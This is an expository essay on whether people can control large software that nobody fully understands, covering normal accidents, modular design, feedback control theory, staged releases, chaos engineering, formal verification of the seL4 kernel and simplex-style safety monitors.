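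Part of the argument applies to all large programs. Engineers can test a bridge with a few loads because its behaviour is continuous: if it holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. Programs lack this continuity. The ticket software passed its tests for passengers aged 12 and 40 but charged the wrong fare when the recorded age was 0. Software also has little of the repetition that makes computer hardware easier to analyse. Hardware has a huge number of possible states too, but it consists of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers need to analyse each circuit only once.

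Nobody can test every state of a complex program. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Parnas argued that people can still rely on large programs because users find the faults that testing missed and programmers then correct them. He mentioned programmers who flew out by helicopter to correct software on navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield's software would have to work the first time it was used, and Parnas knew of no large program that had done so. Its designers couldn't know exactly what the attacker's missiles and decoys would look like, nobody could stage a realistic rehearsal, and the attack would be over before anyone could find and repair a fault.

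The panel he had left disagreed. It concluded that the software was feasible if the designers chose a decentralized system, in which groups of weapons needed little coordination with one another. This design would help considerably with the problem of size by removing many of the possible interactions, but it would help less with the lack of rehearsal, since each group would still meet the real attack for the first time. The United States never built the complete shield, so the dispute had no practical test.

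Few systems meet all the conditions that Parnas's conclusion depends on. A bank, for example, can run a new accounting program beside the old one for a month and compare the totals. His argument therefore doesn't establish that people can't control large software in general. It does show that their confidence in ordinary software comes mostly from using and repairing it rather than from understanding it beforehand.

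### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a related conclusion from industrial accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other valves that should have been open were shut. Each fault was small and of a familiar kind, but for a critical period the operators couldn't work out how the faults were interacting.

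Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties. A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. It is tightly coupled when one process follows another quickly, with little slack, so that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Complex interactions make it likely that small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody understands at the time, and tight coupling leaves people too little time to work it out. Perrow held that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

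Accidents can be unavoidable without being frequent. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and the years are independent. It will probably run for 50 years without one, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. With 100 such plants, the chance of at least one accident in any given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Both properties are also hard to counteract. An extra safety device is another part that can fail or mislead operators, as the light did. Complex interactions require operators free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both. Researchers who studied organizations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews, disputed that. Perrow also placed industries on his chart by judgement, without measuring either property, so it is hard to specify an accident record that would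 prove him wrong.

His distinction is still useful for software because patching affects the two properties differently. Patches add unplanned connections almost automatically, as the stored age of 0 did, but they don't necessarily tighten the coupling. A wrong fare harms one passenger at a time, and the railway has weeks to notice the lost income and issue corrected bills. A share-trading program with an equally tangled history can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. People may therefore have far more control over one program than over another that is equally hard to understand.

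### What follows when nobody understands a system

The weak form of this view is that a system nobody understands will sometimes fail in ways its owners couldn't foresee. The number of possible interactions and the record of faulty fixes both support this well. The strong form is that the people responsible have lost control of the system. That follows from the weak form only if at least one further condition holds: the harm comes too fast to correct, people have no safe way to stop the system, or they can't tell a bad result from a good one without understanding how the system produced it.

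Parnas's missile shield meets all of these conditions. It would act within minutes, switching it off during an attack would be a failure, and nobody would know beforehand whether it worked. The ticket machine meets none of them as long as the ticket office is open. Most of the systems that worried Weizenbaum fall between these two, and he didn't examine the conditions one by one.

Reviewers of Weizenbaum's book mostly argued about matters other than incomprehensible programs. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research at Stanford, wrote a hostile review. Its objections, which Weizenbaum (1976) discussed in *A Response to John McCarthy*, mainly concerned the limits of machine reasoning, the value of science and the book's supposed politics. Weizenbaum accepted one point that does bear on incomprehensible programs, which is that a task nobody should do is no better for being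 done without a computer. If a way of choosing bombing targets is wrong, it is still wrong when officers apply it by hand and can explain every step. Part of Weizenbaum's objection to opaque programs was therefore an objection to what they were used for.

Weizenbaum also denied having said that people should give up on a problem they haven't solved in twenty years. He quoted his own book, where he had written that it would be wrong to argue purely from present ignorance that something is impossible for computers. Similarly, the fact that nobody understands a system today doesn't prove that nobody can, as Wiener had conceded from the start.

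Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, one of Dendral's developers, came closest to answering the argument about control. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he admitted that programs are hard to understand and called this a great shortcoming. But he objected to Weizenbaum's advice that scientists renounce projects with irreversible side effects they can't entirely foresee. He wrote that almost any research on energy, communication or transport has unforeseeable effects, so the rule would forbid nearly everything worth doing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the weak form is reason enough to abandon a system, but it takes less account of Weizenbaum's other condition, that the effects are irreversible.

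Buchanan himself proposed that programs are dangerous mainly in the hands of poor managers. In his account, a competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. A program is also less dangerous if it can display its line of reasoning and people can query its assumptions and methods. Dendral had an explicit theory of chemistry to display, but a patchwork program may have no such theory. A trace of every rule it applied to a student's ticket would show an age of 0 but not that the 0 stood for a college card.

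If a competent manager must understand the basis of a system's decisions, then nobody can competently manage a system when nobody knows that basis, and Buchanan has conceded most of Weizenbaum's case. Elsewhere in the review, he asked only that managers understand the scope and limitations of their tools before using them. People can often learn these from experience, without knowing how the tool works inside. They can't if the first serious use is the one that matters, which was Parnas's objection to the missile shield.

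## The view that control does not require understanding the whole

Most software, unlike a missile shield, gets many chances to work, and people repair it in between. Defenders of large systems start their argument from this record of everyday use.

Matt Welsh wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that nobody understands how large AI models work. W. B. Langdon replied in a letter to the magazine, *The End Is Not Clear* (July 2023), that this was already true of large computer systems. Because of staff turnover and other practicalities, neither the team that wrote such a system nor the team that now maintains it fully understands it. Some systems exceed a billion lines of code, which would take one person 2,500 years to read at 200 lines an hour. Yet people all over the world use and benefit from them every day.

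In his exchange with Langdon, Welsh granted that modern software is incredibly complex. He replied that people can still inspect its source code directly, by hand or with analysis tools, while a large AI model is essentially a mass of numbers. This doesn't answer Langdon, who was writing about the whole system, because being able to read any part of a program doesn't mean understanding all of it. But it does help Welsh's argument, because if a fault appears in one part of a program, someone can read that part.

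The letter names no particular system, and daily use doesn't prove control. The railway's ticket software, for example, sold tickets every day while the college's students travelled free. The defenders still have to explain how people can inspect, change and stop a system when they don't understand most of it. They argue that the structure of large systems lets people deal with one part at a time, and that feedback lets them correct what they didn't foresee.

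### Why people can work on one part at a time

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which in turn consist of smaller subsystems. The parts of one subsystem tend to affect one another much more strongly than they affect anything outside it. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the effects between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

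His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. Suppose that differences within a room halve every half hour and differences between rooms halve every day. After five hours, a 10-degree difference between two cubicles in the same room has shrunk to about 0.01 degrees, while a 10-degree difference between two rooms is still about 8.7 degrees.

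Simon took two results about such systems from his earlier mathematical work with Albert Ando. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. A person in charge of one room can ignore the other rooms today, and to plan for next week she needs only one temperature from each room, not one from every cubicle. In a program with this structure, a programmer who maintains the card payment code can ignore how the machine works out fares, as long as she receives the right amount to charge.

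Simon also gave a reason to expect this structure in anything that develops gradually. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts and then combines them, so he loses only a few steps when interrupted. Simon estimated that if one step in a hundred is interrupted, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation of the averages gives about 2,000 times (2.3 million steps against 1,170). By the same reasoning, a program that has survived decades of staff departures and half-finished patches probably has some parts that work on their own.

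However, Simon called near-decomposability a rather strong property, which vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have. He thought it was common in nature and society, with exceptions such as consumption, which is strongly connected to most industries in an economy. A database that every program reads has a similar position in software. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further problem of non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes. A slightly warm wall warms the next room slightly, but one wrong character passed between programs can stop the receiving program completely. Programmers can therefore ignore a weak connection only if somebody has made sure that little can go wrong across it.

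### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed a rule for dividing software into parts that people can handle separately. He pointed out that the systems most often cited as problems were already highly modular, and he thought their designers had chosen the wrong modules. Programmers usually drew a flowchart and made each major step a module. Parnas advised them to list the design decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of those decisions from the others. He called this information hiding.

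He tried both methods on a small indexing program. It takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to make every possible version, and prints them all in alphabetical order. A reader can then look up a title under any of its words. One design decision was to pack four characters into each unit of storage to save memory.

In the flowchart design, several modules read the stored lines directly, so a programmer who changes the packing has to change every module. In Parnas's design, only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores the lines. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 40. A programmer can change the packing, or move some of the lines out of memory, by rewriting the storage module alone. She can do this without reading the sorting code or telling its maintainer about the change.

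The railway could have applied the same rule by having one module return only what a passenger pays and who owes the rest. The shortcut of setting the student's age to 0 would have stayed inside that module. The second programmer would have used the module to find out who owed the rest, so his bill would never have depended on the shortcut.

The paper's evidence is modest. Parnas wrote that a good programmer could produce the indexing program within a week or two, and he had used his method successfully in a class project. He called it his subjective judgement that people could understand his version one module at a time. Programmers have since adopted information hiding almost everywhere, but that shows only that they find it useful.

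An interface, the agreed way in which one module uses another, can also reveal more than its designer intended. In his own design, Parnas had specified the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, although the other modules didn't need to know it. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start, and he classed it as a design error. Interfaces also reveal facts that nobody specified. If a module has always answered within a millisecond, someone may write code that fails when an answer takes a second. Some of the chains of faulty fixes in Linux crossed from one subsystem into another. Information hiding reduces the number of connections a programmer has to consider, but she can't be certain which ones remain.

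### How much a controller has to know

People use feedback to correct the effects of connections they don't know about. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired one and turns the heating on or off. It works equally well whether an open window or a cold night has cooled the room.

Feedback about separate parts can also make an otherwise impossible search easy. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly can expect to test half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, she needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Testing a single module gives similar feedback, so programmers can make progress without testing every state of a program. But a module test, like a click, gives information about only one part. The railway's rules for free travel and half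 fares could each have passed a test, but together they still put the baby on the college's bill.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, worked out a limit on what any controller can achieve. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagined a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes.

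Suppose operators face 12 disturbances and have 3 responses. Each outcome can appear at most once per column, and so at most three times in the table. The operators choose one cell in each of the 12 rows, which means that the number of different outcomes is at least

12 ÷ 3 = 4.

If only one outcome is acceptable, three responses can produce it for at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Here the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

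Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment. No new machine can break it, but it doesn't prove that a real system meets the assumption. Software often doesn't meet it, because restarting a program fixes many different faults in the same way. Ashby extended the law to such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 12 ÷ 3k, so a single outcome is possible when k = 4.

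*The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet copes with many dangers and opportunities. The page presents this as a contradiction of Ashby's principle that only variety can destroy variety. The example does contradict that short wording, but the extended version of the law allows for it. Operators can therefore manage with few responses if each works for many faults, and they may not need to know which fault has occurred.

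### Whether a good controller must have a model

Ashby's later paper with Roger Conant, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), proves a much narrower theorem than the one people often take from it. They read it as proof that nobody can control what they don't understand, so it seems to conflict with his earlier work.

They measured success by how little the outcomes vary, using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 2 bits if four outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator assigns a response to each state of the system.

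The proof is short. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, with different outcomes. The outcomes would vary less if it chose the response with the more likely outcome more often, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one without changing the outcomes. This leaves a rule with one response per state, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system.

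In this sense, an operator who has never seen the code has a model of the ticket service if she follows instructions on a card to do nothing when sales are normal, add computers when the service is slow and roll back when payments fail. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some regulators that are not models work equally well, though these are unnecessarily complex. They assumed that the frequencies of the system's states are constant or change slowly, which is doubtful for a program patched every week. Entropy also measures only how constant the outcomes are, so a service that always fails in the same way gets a perfect score.

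John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, called this notion of a model "rather silly". He noted in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that merely copied the system's state as its response would qualify. The theorem's proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly. Wentworth gave conditions under which an optimal regulator really must contain a model. Information has to arrive in stages, the regulator has to store as little of it as possible, and later information must be able to change the task in enough different ways. Maintainers face something like the last condition, because they don't know what change someone will request next. This suggests that they need a fuller model than operators whose task stays the same, as Naur also believed.

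Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agreed that the 1970 proof doesn't establish the claim in its title, and proved a different result. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay in acceptable states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives information. But the beliefs may be trivial: a heater that runs constantly, where constant heat is needed, can be interpreted as having one belief that never changes. Neither theorem therefore shows that operators must understand a program's code. Operators need to distinguish the conditions that call for different responses, and how much knowledge that takes depends on the system.

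### Operating a system by its results

Suppose the railway now sells tickets through a phone app, which sends a million requests a day to the railway's computers. If a programmer rewrites the fare rules, operators who haven't read the new code can still introduce it gradually.

They start by choosing a few measurements to monitor and learning their normal range. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), written by Netflix engineers, recommends measuring where the system meets its users. Netflix's main measurement is the number of videos customers start per second. Its engineers also watch finer measurements of individual services, which can reveal trouble that no customer has felt. The railway might monitor the number of tickets sold per minute and the share of payments that fail.

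The operators then release the new version to a small share of users. Programmers call this canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. The railway could send 1% of requests to the new version, compare the results with those of the old one and increase the share in steps.

The programmer may also have put the new student fare behind a feature switch, a setting that turns a function on or off without a new release. The operators can then withdraw that fare and keep the other changes. But switches, like optional fixes, multiply the possible combinations of settings, and the team will have tested few of them.

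If the measurements get worse, the operators roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. A rollback works for many faults, like the restart in Ashby's extended law, because it removes any fault that the new code introduced. It can still fail, for instance if the new version has changed stored data so that the old version can't read it.

Companies report good results from staged release. According to Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that staged release can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens go through this step. Waze made its estimate without a comparison group, and even by that estimate, three quarters of incidents would have to be prevented by other methods.

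Engineers at Netflix go further and cause failures on purpose, a practice they call chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the procedure using Netflix's program Chaos Monkey as an example. The engineers choose a measurement of normal service, here the number of videos started per second, and predict that losing one server won't change it. Chaos Monkey then shuts down a server at random to test the prediction. The engineers have found a weakness if the number changes, and otherwise have more reason to trust the system.

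They do this on the live service because nobody can realistically reproduce a large system in a test environment, as *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) explains. The paper also lists rules for these experiments, such as basing them on real events and minimizing side effects. In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe a later Netflix platform that generates and runs the experiments automatically. Their reason is that it is difficult to know whether a system's protective mechanisms will work when part of it fails. The experiments provide some of the rehearsal that Parnas's missile shield lacked, at least for failures that someone has thought of.

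### What a trial release can miss

A staged release finds a fault only if the fault occurs during the trial. Suppose a fault affects 1 request in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that a trial of 10,000 requests misses it completely is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, the operators need n requests, where

n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 46,000.

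At 1% of a million requests a day, that takes four to five days. During that time the fault affects about one request a day, compared with 100 a day after a full release, so the trial reduces the harm even before anyone notices the fault.

These figures understate how hard the fault is to notice. If 1 request in 1,000 fails for other reasons, such as a lost phone connection, the operators expect 46 failures in 46,000 requests. The fault raises this to about 51, but the count normally varies by about 7 in either direction. With 900,000 requests, they expect 900 ordinary failures, give or take 30, so the 90 extra failures stand out. Collecting 900,000 requests takes 90 days at a 1% share, so the operators have to increase the share, and expose more passengers, before they have good evidence.

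Many faults depend on the date or the passenger. For example, a trial in the second week of the month never runs the college's monthly bill, however many requests it includes.

Monitors also show only what someone chose to measure. When the students began to travel free, ticket sales would have stayed the same or risen, and no payment would have failed. A chaos experiment would also have passed, since the service could lose a server and keep issuing free tickets. The railway noticed the fault through its lost income, a different and slower measurement. Operators can add a measurement for every fault they have met before, but to detect a new kind they depend on an existing measurement that happens to respond to it.

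### When the first error does the damage

Wiener's condition for control was that people understand a machine before it does irreversible harm, or U < H. Feedback replaces the time to understand with two times that are often much shorter. If D is the time people or monitors need to notice trouble and S is the time they need to bring the system to a safe state, the condition becomes

D + S < H.

The best argument for the view is that operators can notice and reverse a bad release within minutes, even if the program has been opaque for decades. But this argument fails if a single error does irreversible harm. A staged release of software that sets radiation doses would reduce the number of patients injured by a fault, but operators might still discover the fault only after it had injured someone.

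Conant and Ashby made the same point about feedback in general. A regulator that responds to errors can never eliminate them, because an error has to occur before it acts. Their example was a cow, whose brain produces more heat when its blood cools. Ordinarily, the cow's nerves detect cold air at the skin, and the response begins before the blood cools. This second kind of regulation can in principle be perfect, but the regulator has to receive information about the cause in time and connect it with the right response. For software, that means knowing in advance which changes or events are dangerous, which is much closer to the understanding that critics such as Weizenbaum demanded.

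Some organizations operate dangerous systems with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Crews with constant turnover launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. When work is most intense, decisions pass from senior officers to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified habits that such organizations share, including close attention to small failures and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

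No crew member understands the whole ship in detail, so the carriers support the view that an organization can control what none of its members fully understands. But the crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes much more slowly than most large software. The researchers also chose organizations that already had good records, so they couldn't tell how often others with the same habits had accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons command, which also had a good record, and found a series of close calls that he thought fitted Perrow's theory better.

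Richard Cook, an anaesthesiologist who studied failures in hospitals and later in software operations, gave the operators an even larger role. He argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain several small faults and normally run partly broken. They keep working because they have backups and the people who run them constantly adapt, for example by moving work away from a part they have learned not to trust. A catastrophe usually requires several faults to combine, and operators often prevent this without anyone else noticing.

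If Cook is right, people can control a system without understanding all of it, but only because they know a great deal about how it behaves in daily use. The railway could lose that knowledge when an experienced operator retires, just as it lost the first programmer's knowledge of the code. Cook also held that operators learn the limits of safe operation by experiencing failure. They get little of that experience at a company where automatic rollback handles almost every fault, and deliberately injecting faults is one way to provide it.

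## The view that critical software should be kept small or proved correct

Some computer scientists want critical software to be correct before anyone relies on it, because learning from errors comes too late when the first one injures a patient. They recommend keeping the software small enough for people to reason about and proving mathematically that it does what its designers specified.

### Programs that fit human reasoning

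The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has faults but never that it has none. He also worked out how reliable the parts of a large program must be. If a program has N parts, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability

pᴺ.

If a program has 1,000 parts that are each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to reach 90%, each part has to be about 99.99% likely to be correct. Dijkstra thought that programmers could not reach such confidence by testing alone and would have to reason about the program's structure.

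People can follow only so many steps of reasoning, however. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through a program. If the programmer can state a fact that is true after each decision, whichever way it went, a reader has to check only two cases per decision, or 20 in all. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only programs like this, where the effort needed to understand them grows in proportion to their length. In his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he advised them to develop a program and its proof of correctness together, because a program written without a proof in mind is hard to prove correct.

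The British computer scientist Tony Hoare reached a similar view after managing a failed software project at the computer maker Elliott Brothers. The company abandoned the project after more than 30 person-years of work, and a senior manager told him the reason: "You let your programmers do things which you yourself do not understand." Hoare described the failure in his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, and concluded that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones, and that simplicity is far harder to achieve.

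Tony Hoare later accepted that most software works well enough without being proved correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he credited careful management, testing and the steady correction of faults found in use. The case for proof is therefore strongest for software whose faults would do too much harm if they were first discovered in use.

### A proof about two lines of code

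Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets a written specification. Hoare introduced a notation for such proofs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form it is

{P} C {Q},

which means that if condition P is true before program C runs, condition Q is true when C finishes.

Suppose the railway writes new code to split a student's fare between the student and the college, in whole pence:

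student = fare ÷ 2, rounded down

college = fare − student

P is the condition that the fare is a whole number of pence, zero or more. Q is the condition that the two shares add up to the fare and neither is negative.

The proof starts from the last line, which sets the college's share to fare − student. The shares therefore add up to student + (fare − student), which equals the fare whatever value the first line gives student. If the fare is zero or more, half of it, rounded down, lies between zero and the fare, so neither share is negative. The proof covers every possible fare, including those no tester would think to try.

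If the programmer had instead given both the student and the college half the fare rounded down, a test with a £10 ticket would pass, but with a fare of £5.01 each share would be £2.50 and a penny would be missing. She would find the error when she tried to write the proof, because twice the rounded half equals the fare only when the fare is an even number of pence.

Proofs about larger programs depend on invariants, which are facts that every operation must leave true. If one of the railway's invariants had been that a passenger's recorded age matches the date of birth, the programmer who recorded students' ages as 0 could not have proved her patch correct, and she would have had to find another way to give them half fare. An invariant preserves some of the knowledge that normally leaves with a programmer, but only if somebody thinks to write it down.

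### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it meets its specification. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how programmers wrote them. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

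The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a tool could decide whether any program charges a child of 12 half fare. For any program A, we can write a ticket program that first runs A, ignores the result and then charges the child half fare. The ticket program charges half fare if A finishes, and never charges anything if A runs forever. The tool could therefore determine whether A finishes, but Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

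Rice's theorem still allows people to prove things about a particular program, as with the split fare. A tool can be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know", and a machine can check a finished proof even when no machine could have found it. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but usually far too many to check one by one. Programmers can avoid hard cases, for example by writing only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, which always finish. The designer of a new program can therefore make it easy to prove correct, but the owner of a 40-year-old codebase has to work with the existing code.

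### The seL4 kernel

The best-known program built for proof is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core that does very few jobs itself. It controls access to memory and passes messages, while device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser explains in *seL4* that this small size makes a proof feasible. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Linux has about 3,600 times as much code.

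Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed to be the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows. They wrote three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines the effect of each operation, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is compiled and run. They proved that every step of the C code matches a step the executable specification permits, and that every step of that specification matches one in the abstract specification. If their assumptions are true, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an endless loop and cannot be subverted by a malformed request.

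The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Most of the remaining work concerned invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. At that rate, the 31.4 million lines of code in Linux would take about 22,000 person-years. This is probably too low, since every operation has to preserve every invariant. If a program has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, there are four times as many combinations to prove.

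The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed before verification began in earnest. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct, and it did not cover about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, later extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs, so it no longer depends on the compiler. The team also proved that a program cannot modify data without permission. This took only 7.4 person-months, because they could work with the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code, and use the earlier proof to show that the result also held for the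 code.

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the seL4 proofs do not cover every configuration and that "verified" does not mean free of bugs. In June 2026, Sison was still working towards a proof that programs cannot leak information through the timing of their operations (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*). Much of a working system also lies outside the kernel, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover complex parts outside it, such as memory management.

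The proof came to about 200,000 lines, too many for anyone on the team to keep in their head. The people responsible for seL4 can still rely on the proof if they trust the proof checker and understand the specification and the assumptions. The abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Formal verification thus reduces, but does not eliminate, what people must understand.

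### What a patch costs to prove again

A patch to proved code may invalidate the proof. Klein and colleagues reported how much work this caused while they were still developing the kernel:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to design and write it | Effort to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
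| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

Adding reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code, but the proof work took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The change broke invariants about permissions in general, so the team had to revise them and prove the new versions for the whole kernel. Small optimizations, by contrast, required proof effort roughly in proportion to their size.

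A proof thus makes the hidden connections between parts visible, though it takes work. If the ticket software had a complete proof and a programmer changed how it records ages, the proof checker would show her each step that no longer worked. In effect, the proof is a regression test that covers every input. Klein and colleagues also pointed out that once the kernel is verified, programmers no longer need one common kind of patch, the kind that fixes departures from the specification.

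The proof needs maintenance as well. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* puts it at nearly a million lines, about five times its size in 2009. According to *Adapting to demand*, the engineers now spend their time adapting existing proofs to rapid and sometimes radical changes in the kernel. The proof is itself a large, constantly patched codebase, which is the situation proof was meant to help with, but unlike ordinary software, it has a checker that rejects bad patches.

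### A small program that watches a large one

Most large programs will never be fully proved correct, but people can sometimes prove a small program that keeps the large one from doing harm. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this design, called the simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a verified monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state it could not recover from.

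Suppose a large, unproved program drives a train to save time and energy. The small program knows the train's speed v, its braking rate b and the length of clear track ahead. From speed v the train needs

v²/2b

to stop. At 40 metres a second, with a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that is 800 metres. But if the small program checks only once a second, it must allow for the worst the large one could do before the next check. If the train can accelerate by at most half a metre per second squared, it could cover another 40 metres and reach 40.5 metres a second, from which it needs 820 metres to stop. The small program therefore lets the large one continue only if there are more than about 860 metres of clear track, and otherwise brakes at once.

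The invariant is that the train can always stop on clear track. People can prove this without reading the large program, which could be a neural network or contain decades of undocumented patches. Engineers can patch the large program without redoing the proof. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control rules from the older, well-tested 747.

The guarantee covers only the danger the monitor checks for, so the train might still skip stations or arrive an hour late. The guarantee also requires reliable sensors and brakes, and the large program must be unable to overwrite the small one's memory or take all the processor's time. Engineers can prevent such interference with separate hardware or with a kernel such as seL4 that keeps programs apart.

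Sometimes there is no simple fallback. A train can usually stop safely, but not in a burning tunnel, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Parnas's missile shield has no safe fallback. In other cases the danger is hard to recognize. A monitor for the ticket software could check that no fare is below zero or above the full price, but the students' free tickets would pass. To catch them, the monitor would need all the fare rules, which would make it about as complicated as the program it was checking.

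### Objections to proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it in other work. Nobody will do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long and dull. They added that real specifications are long and change constantly, and that a small change to a program can require a completely new proof.

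Machine checking answers much of the first part. A small program can check every step of a proof that no person would want to read, and experts can examine that checker closely because everyone uses the same one. There is also some independent evidence that this works. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. After about six years of processor time, it had found no wrong output from the proved parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof.

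The second part of the objection has held up better. Re-proving seL4 after a change sometimes took little work, but the reply permissions show that even a small patch can require a great deal. This matters little for a kernel whose job rarely changes, but it is a serious problem for a ticket system whose owner changes the fares every year.

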